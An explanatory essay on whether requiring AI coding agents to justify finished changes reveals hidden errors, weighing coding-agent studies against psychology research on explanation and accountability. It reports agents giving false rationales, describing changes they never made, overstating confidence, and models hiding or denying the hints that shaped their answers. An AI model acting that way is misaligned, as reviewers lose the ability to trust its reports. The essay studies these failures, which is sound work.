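# Requiring AI Agents to Justify Finished Work: Does It Reveal Hidden Errors?

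## What it means for an agent to justify finished work

An AI coding agent is a language model that carries out a programming task in many steps, using tools such as a command line and a file editor. A user describes a bug or a missing feature. The agent reads the code, edits files, runs tests and submits a *change* (or patch), the set of edits that make up its finished work. Developers often also want a *rationale*, a short text written after the work that gives reasons why the change is right. They want it partly because somebody has to decide whether to accept the code, and partly because they hope that having to defend the work will reveal mistakes that the agent's own tests missed.

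A coding agent can give a false reason for believing that its work is correct. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case, found by checking the claims in coding agents' reasoning against the code. An agent running on the model DeepSeek-V3.2 was working on Flipt, an open-source program for switching software features on and off. It had to make Flipt reject invalid settings for Redis, a data store that can serve as a cache, so it added a function named validate to the Redis part of the configuration. While working, it wrote that the loader, the code that reads in the configuration, "will call validate on RedisCacheConfig because it has a validate method". But the loader validates only the top-level sections of the configuration, so nothing calls the new function, and Flipt still accepts the invalid settings.

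Suppose the agent had then had to defend its change. The two sentences below are constructed, not taken from the study, but they stay close to what the agent had already written:

> Flipt now rejects invalid Redis settings when it loads its configuration, because RedisCacheConfig has a validate method and the loader calls that method on every section that defines one. The codebase's other settings already follow this convention, so the loader needs no edits.

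This justification is false because one clause is wrong about code that the change never touches. It still reads well, since it names real code, gives a reason, and accounts for the missing edits to the loader, where a sceptical reader ought to look. Wang and colleagues point out that such errors are harder to spot than a wrong name, because everything the claim mentions exists and only tracing the code reveals the mistake.

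Real examples look similar. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had an agent assess a finished patch written by another agent running on the same model. The assessing agent called the patch "a correct and complete fix", praised it as minimal and focused, and put its chance of success at 92%, but the patch failed.

### The texts around a change

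The validate method that nothing calls is a *hidden error*, a defect in a finished change that the agent's own checks did not reveal. Coding agents often fail this way, according to Wang and colleagues, producing patches that pass the agent's own validation but don't do what the task asked.

The false sentence about the loader comes from the agent's *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, which is the text a model produces while working, before its final answer. A trace can still affect the code because the agent may make more edits after writing it. But providers of commercial models typically hide the traces, so users mostly read text written after the work is done.

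Some of that later text is a *work report*, the agent's account of what it did. "Added a validate method to RedisCacheConfig" would be a true report of the Redis change; the error is in the reasons given for it. Reports can also be false. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' descriptions with the code in 23,247 pull requests, which are proposed changes that maintainers review before merging. It found a clear mismatch in 1.7% of them. Among 432 full or partial mismatches sorted by hand, the most common kind, at 45%, was a description claiming changes that the agent had never made. The 1.7% is a rough figure, because the automatic score behind it compares features such as the description's length and the file types it mentions, and it missed almost half of the clear mismatches in a hand-labelled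 sample. The score would probably not flag the Redis rationale, since the change does contain the method described.

Justifying differs from explaining, too. An explanation sets out how the code works, and an explanation of the Redis change could cover every rule in the new method correctly. A critic looks for what is wrong, and might instead start by asking what calls the method. In practice people mix all of these. Google's guide for its programmers, *Writing good CL descriptions*, calls for a description of what a change does and why it is being made. It adds that the description might also cover why the approach is the best one, and should mention any shortcomings.

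A true account also differs from a *faithful* one, which states the real causes of the output. As far as anyone can tell from the trace, the constructed Redis rationale would be faithful, because the agent apparently did leave the loader alone because of that assumption, but the assumption was wrong. An account can also be true but unfaithful, as when an agent copies a familiar fix and then supplies a correct argument that played no part in choosing it. *Position* (Xu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) argues that coding systems should deliver justifications along with their programs, and it combines two demands in one property, "semantic faithfulness". A justification should accurately reflect the system's internal process, and software should be able to verify it against the code. For finding hidden errors, the match with the code matters more, and the Redis case is a reason to treat the two demands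 separately.

### Three routes from a rationale to a repair

An agent writes its rationale after its last edit, so the rationale itself doesn't change the code. Requiring a rationale therefore can't improve anything unless a further step follows.

An agent asked to justify its work may notice a gap and revise. Writing "the loader calls that method" could prompt it to check the loader's source, where it would find no such call, or it could just repeat the assumption. In the real case, the agent had already stated the claim once in its trace, while it could still edit, and it submitted the faulty change anyway. This is a single case, and a request for a defence may work differently from a passing remark in a trace, but it shows that stating a false claim doesn't always expose it.

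Alternatively, a reader may notice the mistake. The rationale indicates that the loader matters, which the diff (the list of edits a reviewer sees) does not, so a maintainer who knows the loader would probably catch the mistake sooner from the rationale than from the code. But the rationale also gives a maintainer who doesn't know the loader a reason to stop looking.

The remaining route is to have a checker test the claims, so that it doesn't matter how convincing the text is. For example, a person or a script can start Flipt with an invalid Redis setting and see whether it rejects the setting. *Abductive Vibe Coding (Extended Abstract)* (2026) proposes tree-shaped rationales for this purpose. The root is the claim that the program is an adequate solution. The agent splits that claim into smaller ones that should together imply it, and keeps splitting until each remaining claim seems precise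 enough to verify directly. A *certificate* is a justification in which every claim must carry evidence that someone else can check.

### The requirement in practice

Most people will encounter the requirement in pull-request descriptions, which Gong and colleagues call the primary channel through which coding agents communicate changes to human reviewers. GitHub's Copilot agent opens pull requests by itself, and GitHub announced in *Copilot coding agent keeps pull request titles and bodies up to date* (2025) that the agent would also revise the description as it acts on reviewers' comments. The stated aim is to show at a glance what has changed, so the description is closer to a work report than to a rationale.

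According to GitHub, the same agent now runs an automated code review on its own changes and revises them before it opens the pull request. In GitHub's example, the agent simplified some overly complicated text-handling code. This made the code tidier, but it doesn't show how many hidden errors the review finds.

Some instructions ask the agent to prove that a change works. Anthropic's *Claude Code power user tips*, a page of advice for the company's coding agent, recommends the prompt "Prove to me this works", which is meant to make the agent compare the program's behaviour with and without the change rather than write an explanation. The tool's documentation advises users to have the agent show test output or a screenshot instead of asserting success. Anthropic's training material offers a standing instruction to run the tests and show the output before reporting a task complete.

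The programmer Simon Willison (2025) sets a stricter standard in *Your job is to deliver code you have proven to work*. He wants every change to come with evidence from manual testing and an automated test that fails if the change is reverted. Such a test could still miss the Redis error. A test that calls `validate` directly would pass with the change and fail without it, but it would never run the loader. Catching the error requires a test that loads a bad configuration.

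Some projects make the human, rather than the agent, responsible for justifying the work. The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* expect contributors to understand and "be able to defend everything" they submit, including anything a tool wrote. If they can't, maintainers may reject the work without a detailed review.

Anthropic also recommends a review by a second agent that sees the diff and the criteria but not the reasoning behind the change, so that it judges the result itself. In the same documentation, Anthropic warns that a reviewer told to look for gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound.

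### Counting what the requirement catches

That warning is about *false alarms*, which are sound changes that someone flags as faulty. Because of them, a count of errors found means little without a count of false alarms. To illustrate the measures with an invented example, suppose agents submit 100 changes, 40 faulty and 60 sound. Each change goes through the requirement, by whichever route, and is either flagged as faulty or not.

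| | Faulty | Sound | Total | Chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20 | 12 | 32 | 62.5% |
| Not flagged | 20 | 48 | 68 | 29% |
| All changes | 40 | 60 | 100 | 40% |

The flags catch 20 of the 40 faulty changes (50%) and wrongly mark 12 of the 60 sound ones (20%). Someone deciding what to do with a particular change needs the last column. Before the requirement, any change had a 40% chance of being faulty. The flags are informative, since a flag raises that chance to 20 in 32 (62.5%) and the absence of one lowers it to 20 in 68, but that still leaves about 29% of the unflagged changes faulty.

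The last column also depends on how many changes were faulty. If the rates stay at 50% and 20% but only 10 of the 100 changes are faulty, the requirement catches 5 faults and flags 18 sound changes, so only 22% of flags point to a real fault. Two studies can therefore report very different figures for the same quality of checking.

These numbers don't prove that writing the rationale exposed the faults. An agent that spent the same extra effort rereading its code, without writing a rationale, might have caught the same 20 faults, so the fair comparison is with that agent. Flagging a fault also doesn't guarantee better code, since the author may fail to fix a real fault or may add needless code to a change that was fine.

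Many studies ask for a probability instead of a flag, which adds two more measures. *Calibration* is how closely the stated probabilities match the actual rate of success. If an agent is well calibrated, about 80% of the changes it rates at 80% should be sound. One failure at 92%, like the one Kaddour and colleagues describe, is weak evidence of poor calibration, because about one in twelve changes with that rating should fail. An average over many changes is better evidence. If an agent's estimates average 80% on the invented batch, where 60% of the changes are sound, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

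*Discrimination* is how well the scores rank sound changes above faulty ones. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen sound change scores higher than a randomly chosen faulty one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The flags in the example, treated as a two-level score, have an AUROC of 0.65. Only the faulty change is flagged in 40% of such pairs (0.5 × 0.8). Another 50% are ties, where both changes or neither are flagged, and these add 25%.

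Good calibration doesn't imply good discrimination, or vice versa. An agent that rates every change in the batch at 60% is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5, so its scores don't help a reviewer choose which changes to inspect. Another agent might give 99% to every sound change and 98% to every faulty one. Its AUROC is 1, but a reviewer who took its percentages at face value would accept all 40 faulty changes.

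### Three views

People who expect different results from such counts disagree about what a late rationale does. Some think explaining exposes mistakes, because an agent that has to spell out why its change works will notice the step it never checked, as the Redis agent might have done when it reached the word "loader". Others think late justification is advocacy, so an agent defending a finished change will write something like the two constructed sentences and make the error harder to see. A third view is that a rationale reveals errors only if someone can check its claims, so the Redis fault would remain until someone loaded a bad configuration and watched what Flipt did.

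## The view that explaining exposes mistakes

Many programmers have found a bug while explaining it to a colleague, before the colleague said anything. Some explain the code line by line to a rubber duck instead, a practice called "rubber-duck debugging". People who expect a written rationale to catch errors think it works in a similar way. To finish the sentence "Flipt now rejects invalid Redis settings because ...", the agent needs to know what calls its new method, and if it has never checked, it should notice that when it tries to write the reason.

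### Students who explain to themselves

The best support for this view comes from research on *self-explanation*, the practice of explaining new material to oneself while studying it. In *Self-Explanations*, Chi, Bassok and colleagues (1989) had eight students work through chapters of a college physics textbook and then talk aloud while they studied three worked examples about forces. A worked example, a bit like a diff, lists the steps but mostly omits the reasons for them. One example has the reader treat the knot where three strings meet as "the body", but gives no reason for choosing the knot over the weight hanging from it.

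The students then solved 19 problems, and the researchers split the students by score into a better half, which averaged 82%, and a worse half, which averaged 46%. While studying, the better solvers had produced about 15 justifications per example, such as the conditions for a step or its purpose, while the weaker solvers had produced fewer than three. The better solvers also said much more often that they didn't understand something, 9.3 times per example against 1.1. Three of the four better solvers had trouble with the knot, and none of the weaker ones did. Both groups had started with an equally patchy grasp of Newton's laws, but the better solvers improved theirs while explaining the examples and the weaker ones barely did.

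This fits the view well, but comparing eight students grouped by their results can't show that explaining caused the better scores. Most of the better solvers' remarks about not understanding also came before an explanation, so noticing a gap seems to have prompted the explaining. For a required rationale to expose mistakes, explaining would have to prompt the noticing.

Five years later, Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994) came closer to testing that in *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*. They gave eighth-graders a 101-sentence text on the human circulatory system. Fourteen students had to explain each sentence after reading it, while ten read the text twice. Scores rose by 32% among the explainers and 22% among the rereaders. The researchers also reconstructed each student's *mental model*, or working picture, of how blood moves through the body. Eight of the 14 explainers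 ended with the most accurate model, compared with two of the nine rereaders who didn't already have it.

One boy's mistake shows how explaining is supposed to correct errors. Before reading, he believed that blood picks up oxygen in the lungs and goes straight to the rest of the body. Then he read that oxygenated blood returns to the heart. Explaining the sentence to himself, he said that the blood must first return to the heart, where it is "pumped through another time". Putting the new fact into his own words made him connect it to his earlier belief, which it contradicted.

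Chi and colleagues propose that self-explaining helps because it makes readers infer things the text leaves out, ties new information to old beliefs, and proceeds in small pieces, so that conflicts turn up one at a time while they are still easy to fix. They contrast this with a student who reads a whole theory and then attempts one complete explanation. A rationale that an agent writes after its last edit looks more like the second case.

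The students also had help that an agent writing a rationale usually lacks. The experimenter asked them to clarify vague explanations, and at 22 places in the text asked what a particular part of the circulatory system was for. A student who said "flowing through there" could expect to be asked "Flowing through what?" An equally specific question about the Redis change would be "Which line calls this method?", but an agent given only a general request to justify its work isn't asked that.

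### How large the benefit is

Researchers have since repeated this kind of experiment many times. *Inducing self-explanation* (Bisra, 2020) reports a meta-analysis of 69 comparisons covering 5,917 learners, which Bisra and four colleagues first published in 2018. Each comparison compares learners who received prompts or instructions to self-explain with learners who received neither. The overall effect was g = 0.55 (95% CI 0.45 to 0.65).

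Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (how widely individual scores spread), with a small correction for sample size. If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, a g of 0.55 means the average learner who self-explained did better than about 71% of the comparison group, which is a respectable effect for a teaching method.

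The benefit varied with what the prompt asked for:

| What the prompt asked for | Effect (g) | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Define or elaborate a concept | 0.87 | 13 |
| Explain a part of the material | 0.68 | 12 |
| Justify someone else's choice | 0.43 | 8 |
| Justify a choice or decision | 0.42 | 20 |
| Explain one's own planning or performance | 0.19 | 3 |

The table leaves out mixed prompts, a residual category and a single study of prompts to predict the next step. Its figures come from different studies, with different subjects, ages and tests, and not from experiments that randomly assigned learners to justify or explain. They therefore don't establish that agents should explain their changes instead of justifying them. The confidence intervals for the two overlap (0.26 to 0.57 for justifying and 0.46 to 0.90 for explaining), and Bisra's follow-up tests didn't find a reliable difference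 between them. Still, the prompts most like a request to defend one's own work are in the lower half of the table, and the interval for explaining one's own planning or performance includes zero.

Prompts given after learners had studied the material worked about as well as prompts given during study, which somewhat weakens the worry about explaining everything at the end. Prompts after study averaged 0.57 across eight comparisons, and prompts during study averaged 0.52 across 57. Telling learners to self-explain before they started averaged much higher, at 1.24, but across only four comparisons, and the differences between timings could be due to chance. The nine comparisons in computer science averaged 0.76, although the differences between subjects could also be due to chance.

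A harder problem for the view is that the measured effect depends on what the comparison group did. Self-explanation had an effect of 0.67 against learners who did nothing extra, 0.35 against learners who received a ready-made explanation, and 0.30 against learners who used some other study technique. Part of the headline figure therefore seems to come from doing extra work of any kind with the material. Extra time is part of this. In the 1994 experiment, the explainers spent an average of 2 hours 5 minutes on the text, and the rereaders 1 hour 6 minutes. Only five of the 69 comparisons found no difference in time between the groups, and their average effect was 0.41. In a study of primary-school mathematics that Bisra describes, the comparison group spent the extra time on more practice problems and got much the same results as the children who explained.

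If this carries over to coding agents, writing an explanation would probably still have some advantage over rereading the change or running more tests with the same effort, though less than 0.55 implies.

The studies' definition of self-explanation also matters. Bisra left out studies in which people explained something to another person, because self-explanation is for the explainer's own benefit and may make sense to nobody else. A rationale, however, is for a reader who will decide whether to accept the work. Explaining to others can also help learners. Chi and colleagues cite a review of 19 studies of small-group learning in which pupils who gave elaborate explanations tended to achieve more, but this was a correlation, and none of the pupils was trying to get a change accepted.

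### Discovering that one doesn't understand

Better test scores are only indirect evidence that explaining reveals gaps. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested this more directly by asking people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zippers, cylinder locks and flush toilets. After writing step-by-step explanations of how some of these devices work, the participants rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the *illusion of explanatory depth*, and found it much stronger for how things work than for facts, procedures or stories.

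This is probably the closest laboratory parallel to what the view predicts. Someone feels sure about a mechanism, tries to write it down, and finds a gap. But the measure is the person's confidence, which can fall without the person finding an error. If writing rationales lowered all of an overconfident agent's estimates by 20 points, its average confidence might match its success rate, but its AUROC would not change, and a reviewer would have no better idea which changes to inspect. For the estimates to guide the reviewer better, confidence has to fall more on faulty changes than on sound ones, and a general drop in self-ratings doesn't show that it does.

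What people have to write also seems to matter. Philip Fernbach, Todd Rogers and colleagues tested this on political policies in 2013, in work whose abstract Kling quotes in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth*. Some participants had to explain in detail how a policy would work, and others had to list their reasons for supporting or opposing it. Explaining the mechanism lowered people's ratings of their own understanding and made their attitudes more moderate, while listing reasons did neither.

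Only part of this has held up. In 2021 Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio reported three preregistered replications, with methods and predictions fixed in advance. People again rated their understanding lower after explaining how a policy works, but their positions didn't become more moderate. The first result matters more here, since the view is about noticing gaps. But the second suggests that noticing a gap may not lead people to change their minds. An agent might likewise admit to some uncertainty about the loader and submit the same change.

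Most rationales mix mechanism and reasons. "This follows the codebase's existing convention" is a reason to approve a change. "Flipt reads the file, builds the configuration, and then calls each section's validate method" is a mechanism. Explaining the mechanism is more likely to expose a gap than giving reasons, but it doesn't guarantee that the gap will be found. In its trace, the Redis agent described a mechanism in which the loader would call the new method, but this was false. People in Rozenblit and Keil's experiments ran out of things to write, whereas a language model rarely does and can fill a gap with a plausible step.

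Students who have just written a program are closer to the agent's situation. In *Students Struggle to Explain Their Own Program Code* (2021), Teemu Lehtinen and colleagues asked beginners in an online programming course to explain the structure and behaviour of small programs they had just submitted. About a third struggled. Answering these questions correctly correlated more strongly with later success in the course than submitting a correct program did.

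So questions about finished code can reveal something that the code itself doesn't show. In this study, they revealed gaps in the students' understanding, often of programs that worked, which the researchers found by reading the answers. If the aim were to find bugs, a bad explanation of a correct program would count as a false alarm. Anyone relying on rationales should worry more about a good explanation of a faulty program, which a study of this kind isn't designed to count.

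### Models that explain their code before fixing it

Researchers have tried rubber-duck debugging with language models. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, from 2023, Xinyun Chen and colleagues had models write code, explain it piece by piece in plain language, and use the explanation to decide whether the code needed fixing. On one benchmark, Spider, the models wrote database queries to answer questions posed in English, with no unit tests to check the queries. Explaining and revising raised accuracy by two to three percentage points overall and by nine on the hardest questions. On other tasks, where the models could also see unit test results, the gains reached 12 points.

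This is evidence for the view, since on Spider nothing outside the model pointed to the error. But the effect was small, and the models are now several generations old. The setting was also favourable, because a database query is short and appears beside the question it must answer, so a model that explains what the query does can compare the two directly. By contrast, the Redis error was in a file that the change never touched, so an accurate line-by-line explanation of the new method wouldn't have mentioned it.

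Later in 2023, Theo Olausson and colleagues examined the explaining step more closely in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* Their models received a program that had failed its tests, explained what was wrong with it, and then wrote a repair. The gains were often modest, and sometimes disappeared, when the researchers compared repair with using the same amount of computation for fresh attempts at the problem. Repairs improved substantially when a stronger model supplied the explanation, and GPT-4 did better with explanations from human programmers than with its own. So a good explanation helped, but the models often couldn't produce one for their own code, even when failed tests had already shown that it contained an error. An agent justifying work with a hidden error has no failed test to alert it, and models tend to be worse at correcting themselves without outside feedback.

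### Explaining something that may be wrong

In nearly all the classroom research, the material to be explained is correct. This matters a great deal when applying the findings to finished work, because learners' explanations are often wrong. Chi and colleagues found that about a quarter of the self-explanations were wrong, both in the physics study and in the one on circulation. Excluding these didn't change the pattern of results, and the researchers suggest that a wrong explanation may even help. Because the text is correct, its next sentences may contradict a mistaken idea the student has just stated.

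*Learning from examples via self explanations* (2018), a chapter on the physics research, is in some tension with this, since it reports that the benefit depends on how accurate and complete the explanations are. Both can be true if wrong explanations do little harm as long as something corrects them. The boy who misunderstood the lungs had a textbook to correct him. An agent defending its own change is explaining material that may be faulty, and if it builds on a faulty sentence, nothing corrects the error. In the Redis case, the closest equivalent to a textbook is the loader's source code, but the agent can write a fluent rationale without opening it.

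The outcomes differ as well. The tests named in Bisra's meta-analysis measure comprehension, inference, recall, problem solving and transfer to new problems. Someone can improve at all of these without getting better at finding defects in work they have already declared finished.

Explaining can even make people worse at noticing exceptions. In *The Hazards of Explanation*, Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013) argue that explaining "why" makes people look for a broad pattern that covers the case. This helps when the pattern is real, but it can lead them to overlook cases that don't fit. In their first experiment, 240 people learned to sort ten imaginary vehicles into two kinds, Dax and Kez. Each vehicle had its own colour, so anyone who memorised the ten colours could sort perfectly. A rule also linked one kind to cold climates and the other to hot ones. The rule always held for half of the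 participants, but failed for two of the ten vehicles for the other half. After each answer, participants learned the right category and then either explained why the vehicle might belong to it or said aloud whatever they were thinking.

When the rule had exceptions, 52% of the explainers never sorted all ten vehicles correctly, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud. Participants had up to 15 rounds and saw the right answer after every vehicle. The explainers learned more about climate and less about the colours, the only reliable guide. When the rule had no exceptions, the explainers seemed to learn slightly faster, but the difference could have been due to chance.

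The second experiment asked 164 people to learn which of ten individuals often gave to charity. Age and personality predicted the answer, perfectly in one version and with exceptions in the other. The comparison group knew from the start that they would have to explain each person's behaviour later, but didn't have to while learning. When there were exceptions, the people who explained while learning made more errors, especially on the exceptions, and they still made more errors on those in the fifth and last round. An earlier version of the study, reported in *Explaining drives the discovery of real and illusory patterns* (Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder, 2011), had found that the harm shrank with repeated exposure. An agent that writes one rationale at the end of a task gets neither repeated exposure nor the correct answers.

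The participants were people learning categories, not programmers defending code, and an agent may not share their tendency. But the Redis error also involves an exception to what looks like a general rule. "The loader calls validate on anything that has a validate method" is the kind of broad pattern that makes a satisfying explanation. It holds for every section except the one the agent was changing, because the Redis settings sit below the level that the loader validates.

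Williams and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which students who had explained causal claims were later more likely to defend such claims by saying how the cause might work, and ignored relevant evidence about whether cause and effect occurred together. For the Redis change, that kind of evidence would come from starting Flipt with an invalid setting and checking whether it reported an error.

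## The view that late justification is advocacy

If explaining a claim makes people more willing to defend it, asking an agent to justify finished work may have the same effect. On this view, the agent has already committed to a change, so it looks for reasons that support it, as a defence lawyer looks for arguments that help a client. Its justification would therefore be unlikely to reveal errors in the change.

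A rationale of this kind can tell a reader almost nothing even if it contains no lies. In the earlier invented batch of 100 changes, 40 were faulty. Suppose the agent writes a convincing rationale for 36 of those and for 57 of the 60 sound changes. A reader who finds a rationale convincing should then lower their estimate of the chance of a fault only from 40% to about 39% (36 in 93), because the agent writes convincing rationales for faulty changes almost as often as for sound ones.

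### Thinking before and after taking a stand

*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) reports the experiment that most directly supports this view. In it, 325 people gave their opinions on affirmative action quotas, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. Some believed their answers would stay anonymous. The others expected to explain and justify their opinions to another participant, whose views they either did not know or believed to be consistently liberal or consistently conservative. Everyone also had five minutes per issue to write down their thoughts, some before marking their opinions on a scale and some after.

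The researchers scored the written thoughts from 1 to 7 for complexity. One participant who scored 1 called capital punishment barbaric and couldn't see why anyone had trouble understanding that. Another, who scored 3, felt that some crimes called for it but worried about executing an innocent person. The average scores were:

| Whom participants expected to answer to | Thoughts written before taking a stand | Thoughts written after taking a stand |
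|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone whose views they didn't know | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Tetlock and colleagues found that people who expected to answer to a stranger, and who hadn't yet taken a stand, considered more sides of an issue than people who answered to nobody. They call this "preemptive self-criticism". People who had already taken a stand responded to the same expectation with "defensive bolstering", mostly writing down reasons why they were right. Taking a stand narrowed people's thinking only when they also expected an audience. An agent asked to justify a finished change has both a commitment and an audience.

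Everyone in the experiment who had to justify their opinions learned this before taking a stand, including the people who went on to bolster. So a standing instruction telling an agent that it will have to defend its change at the end may not improve the justification it writes. The warning could still make the agent more careful while it works. The experiment can't show whether it would, because the people who bolstered wrote nothing down before they committed themselves.

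The differences are also small for a seven-point scale, and more complex thinking isn't necessarily more accurate. Seeing two sides of the death penalty doesn't necessarily bring someone closer to a right answer, whereas a change to a program either works or doesn't. Some experiments did measure accuracy. In 1987 Tetlock and Kim found that people who expected to justify their predictions about others' answers to a personality test predicted more accurately and with more realistic confidence. But Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, found that the same expectation did harm in another task. Their participants predicted, for example, a student's grades from how many hours he studied each week. Adding irrelevant facts, such as how often he played tennis, pulled the predictions toward the average, especially among people who expected to justify them. These people used more of the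 information but were no better at telling which of it was useful.

Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed this research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and concluded that having to answer to someone is most likely to produce careful, self-critical thought when people learn about it before they form an opinion. The audience's views should also be unknown, and the audience should be reasonably well informed, care about accuracy, be more interested in how people reach a judgment than in what they conclude, and have a legitimate reason to ask. Tetlock later told Beck, in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. Even favourable forms don't always help. *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* reports no significant benefit from holding people accountable for either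 their process or their outcomes.

A request for a rationale after the last edit fails the first of these conditions. It may also fail the condition that the audience's views be unknown, because any agent trained on public code has seen that maintainers like small diffs, passing tests and respect for the project's conventions. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, suspect that laboratory studies overstate the benefits of accountability because participants usually don't know which procedures their evaluators approve of, and so have to find a broadly defensible one. When everyone knows the approved procedure, people may simply show that they followed it, as an agent would by writing "This follows the codebase's existing convention."

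Coding agents have an advantage over most people in these studies because they can undo a change in seconds, if whoever asks for the rationale also lets them reopen the work. Tetlock's account of bolstering, as he gave it to Beck, concerns people who must answer for something they can't undo. But people may bolster even when they can still change course. Tetlock and colleagues describe a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw in which decision makers put the most new resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board.

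### Reasons for choices people didn't make

Bolstering starts from a position the person really holds. Other experiments suggest that people can produce reasons just as easily when those reasons had nothing to do with the choice.

In a study Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers chose between four pairs of nylon stockings. *Stranger than Fiction* recounts that the pairs were identical and that people tended to prefer the one furthest to the right. When asked why they had chosen it, they gave reasons, but nobody mentioned its position. Psychologists call this *confabulation*, in which someone who has no access to the real reason gives another one without meaning to deceive.

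Nisbett and Wilson could see the effect of position only across the whole group, so they couldn't show that any one shopper's reason was false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, solved this problem by secretly swapping people's choices. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In three of 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face and asked participants why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% by any measure. Their reasons for the swapped faces were as confident, detailed and emotional as their reasons for faces they had really chosen. Some participants named features that only the substituted face had, so those features couldn't have been why they chose the other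 one.

The effect appears with moral opinions as well as with taste in faces. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012), 160 people in a park rated their agreement with 12 moral statements. A slip of paper with weak glue then changed two of the statements into their opposites. Someone who had agreed that governments should not monitor e-mail on a large scale now seemed to have agreed that they should. Participants read the altered statements aloud and explained their ratings. Sixty-nine percent missed at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally against their own earlier opinion at least once.

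These results are mixed evidence on whether giving reasons exposes errors. People corrected about 47% of the reversals, either on the spot or by saying afterwards that something had felt wrong. Neither experiment included people who looked at the altered choice without having to explain it, so the results can't show whether explaining made the reversals easier or harder to notice.

Participants may also have noticed more swaps than they reported. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran a computer version with 64 people and measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. The pupils widened on swapped trials whether or not people reported the swap, and participants often admitted later that they had noticed and kept quiet. Few participants had swapped trials of every kind, so the finer comparisons are weak. If Grassi and colleagues are right, people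 know their own minds better than the earlier studies implied. Someone relying on a rationale could still be misled, though, because many participants who had noticed something wrong gave the reasons they were asked for instead of mentioning the problem.

### Reasoning as persuasion

In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that reasoning evolved mainly for exchanging arguments, so that people could persuade others and judge what others told them. On this account, people who think only of reasons for their own side aren't reasoning badly, because they can normally leave the objections to an opponent who has a strong incentive to find them.

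The theory explains why people who reason alone often entrench their mistakes, and why arguing in a group often corrects them. Mercier and Sperber point to a logic puzzle in which people must choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. In a 1998 experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil, 9% of students working alone solved it, compared with 75% of groups. The group members mostly had the same poor first ideas, but they had to defend them to people who could object.

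If this theory is right, a rationale presents only one side of an argument, and the agent can't be expected to supply the other. The theory also predicts that people scrutinise their own reasons less strictly than other people's. However, it is a theory about human evolution, and many psychologists dispute it. Language models did not evolve to win arguments, although they learned to write from people who, according to the theory, did. We would need evidence from models to know whether they give reasons in the same way.

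### What models leave out of their reasons

Miles Turpin and colleagues produced some of the first such evidence in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions preceded by a few solved examples in which the right answer was always (A). This made the models more likely to answer (A). This and similar biases cut accuracy by as much as 36% across 13 kinds of task. The models explained their thinking before answering, but of the 426 explanations for biased answers that the researchers read, only one mentioned the bias, while the rest argued for the answer on its merits.

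The models in that study are now very old, and newer ones reason at length before they answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on two of these newer models. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option, and looked at the cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

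Planted hints are artificial, so Iván Arcuschin and colleagues looked for rationalization without them. They asked models, for example, whether one river is longer than another, and then whether the second is longer than the first. Some models answered yes to both and gave a separate plausible argument for each answer. The researchers counted such contradictions in 13% of the pairs for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned first. A model can therefore fail to disclose most hints and still very rarely argue for both sides of a question.

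These tests compare answers with explanations without examining the model's internal computation. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced that computation as Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. They found two processes running in parallel, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out its last digit. The model had learned how to add separately from how people explain addition, so when asked how it got 95, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

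Later that year, Jack Lindsey, also at Anthropic, ran what amounts to a choice-blindness experiment on Claude. He inserted an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to write it. The model usually called the word an accident, so it did better than most people did with the faces. But when Lindsey also planted the idea of that word in the model's earlier internal activity, the model tended to accept the word as intended and made up a reason for it. Its answer therefore depended partly on a record of what it had been about to write, not just on the text. This is evidence against the simplest version of the advocacy view, that a model will accept as its own and defend whatever appears under its name.

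Findings from 2026 are mixed. In *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning*, William Walden went beyond omission by asking models directly about unusual content in the prompt. The models often denied relying on hints they had demonstrably used, even when they were allowed to use them.

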